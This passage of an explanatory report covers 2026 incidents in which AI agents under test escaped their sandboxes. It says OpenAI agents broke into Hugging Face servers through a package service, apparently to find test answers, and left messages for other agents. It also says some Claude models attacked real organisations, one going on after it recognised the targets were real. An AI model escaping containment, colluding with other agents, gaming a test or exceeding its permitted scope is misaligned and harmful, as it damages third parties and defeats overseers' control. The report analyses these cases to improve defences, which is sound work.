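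The fourth mistaken assumption was that isolation would affect only the agent. Many companies run monitoring software on their employees' computers, and their security teams asked why it couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork. The virtual machine that confined Claude was blocking it. Anthropic lets administrators collect activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Companies that adopt Cowork therefore lose part of their detection layer when they add this layer to limit damage.

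### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off many of the safeguards its customers' models have, to measure the models' full ability. This was a real instance of the removal test, because without those layers the test environment had to contain the models by itself.

Several agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the test's answers. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. The company also found its published software clean, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into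 Attackers*.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software packages. That exception was the weakness, because the packages came through Artifactory, a commercial product that OpenAI ran on its own network and that could itself reach the internet. An attacker who controlled Artifactory could use its connection. The agents found flaws in it that its maker didn't know about. OpenAI's later technical report describes what happened to each boundary.

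| Boundary | What happened | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around an agent | Failed: agents took control of the virtual machine it ran in | High-risk code must run in stronger sandboxes based on virtual machines |
| Block on direct internet access | Stopped a direct attempt, but agents went round it through Artifactory | Separate network limits for the sandbox and for the cluster of machines around it |
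| Artifactory | Failed more than once | Removed from this research environment |
| Separation between agents | Failed: agents left messages for one another in Artifactory | Models get training in distrusting unauthorised instructions |
| Monitoring | Raised alarms, but staff did not stop the tests in time | Wider monitoring and firmer rules for pausing a test |
| Cloud company Modal's platform | Held: agents took over one customer's application but not the platform | No change reported |

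Artifactory was a common-mode failure because it gave the agents both a way out and a place to share discoveries, which let separate test runs work together. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed in their messages. Impossible tasks evidently gave the agents a strong reason to look for another way to succeed.

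OpenAI also missed several chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message system and reaching the internet. In June, staff traced a security alert to the tests but decided not to stop them. On July 5, they discovered that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. Staff rebuilt it, blocked the known flaw and restarted the tests on July 7, but agents were on the internet again by the next day.

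The repair fixed the flaw but kept Artifactory as the way out. A design that assumed the rebuilt service would also fail would have limited that service's own internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports a related problem on July 19, when a different model regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left behind.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it had learned from the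 incident. It now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

In its new design, OpenAI assumes that any single program, service or machine may be compromised, and uses independent layers to contain the damage. This is close to the strict rule for defence in depth. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, though outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked key findings.

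### Anthropic's test environments

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during six of those runs. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it.

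These three models were working in environments supplied by a testing company, Irregular, where a configuration mistake had left internet access open, so they didn't have to break out. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. The newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but the oldest carried on after recognising the same thing.

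Spot checks were unlikely to find these six runs among 141,006. A review of a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks.

Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' recklessness and their tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. That layer failed before the tests began, and there was no working layer behind it.

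The company has since added a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to check that the sandbox is sealed before every test, confirm that the tasks are solvable, and monitor each run live. Prompts should now tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access. If the network setting is wrong, the instruction still applies, but the claim would be false and give the model a reason to doubt what it sees.

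A sealed sandbox isn't always possible. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. For such tests on its unreleased models, Anthropic now works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

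### Custom parts and established software

Anthropic concludes from its experience with the three products that established isolation software held, while the parts the company had built itself failed. It advises caution with custom components, because attackers have tested the standard ones for much longer.

The examples only partly support this. Claude Code read project settings too early, a mistake in Anthropic's own code. But the part of Cowork that checked outgoing connections worked as designed, and an established product with the same list of approved domains would have let the same files out. Custom parts also do jobs that no standard product can, such as deciding when a user has agreed to trust a folder, so a designer can rarely avoid them.

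OpenAI's incident is evidence against trusting software just because it is established. Artifactory, a commercial product from an outside supplier, failed repeatedly. However, it is a package manager, and OpenAI had made it part of the boundary around programs that were trying to get out. The agents also exploited a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel because the machine was running an affected version, so even software with a long record of resisting attacks needs prompt updates.

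It is more useful to ask whether attackers have tested the software at the job the designer is giving it. Modal's isolation, which keeps customers' programs separate, passed such a test. Anthropic's review of its recent internal evaluations also found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software, although models exploited several configuration mistakes. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how hard the models tried to break through.

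### Testing a sandbox layer by layer

Willison complains that most sandbox products are too poorly documented for him to know how far to trust them, and he praises Anthropic's account as an exception. A score would make products easier to compare, but buyers should check whether it is based on separate tests of each layer. Cowork would have scored well on a test that counted only escapes from the virtual machine, even while users' files were leaving through an approved domain.

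The removal test suits sandboxes too, and the incidents suggest several starting points for it:

| What the attacker starts with | What the tester checks | Incident that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| A project folder the user hasn't agreed to trust | Whether any code in it runs | Claude Code's settings file |
| The user's own instructions to the agent | Whether credentials can leave | The phishing exercise |
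| An account on an approved service | Whether files can reach that account | Cowork's domain check |
| Full control inside the sandbox | Whether file and network limits still hold | OpenAI's test sandbox |
| Control of a service the sandbox may contact | Whether that service offers a way out | Artifactory |

A product that passed four of these tests and failed the fifth would average 80%, which would not show which layer failed. Separate results for each layer would be more useful. Naming the model that carried out the attacks would also help, since a sandbox that holds against one model may not hold against its successor.

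Under Anthropic's guidance for outside testers, the model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with people watching closely and no internet access. Ideally, this happens inside a second sandbox, in case the first one fails. OpenAI plans to have its models test its security boundaries continuously, because an unrelated change can open a gap in a system that was secure the week before.

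### The European Commission's response

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On August 2, the Commission gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It requested information from both companies in October and received their replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. It wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their risk assessments since.

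In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It had not announced any proceedings by then. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

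The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it doesn't cover models still under test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as with Hugging Face. On that reading, a company keeps the exemption only while its containment works, so it has a legal as well as a technical reason to plan for the sandbox to fail.
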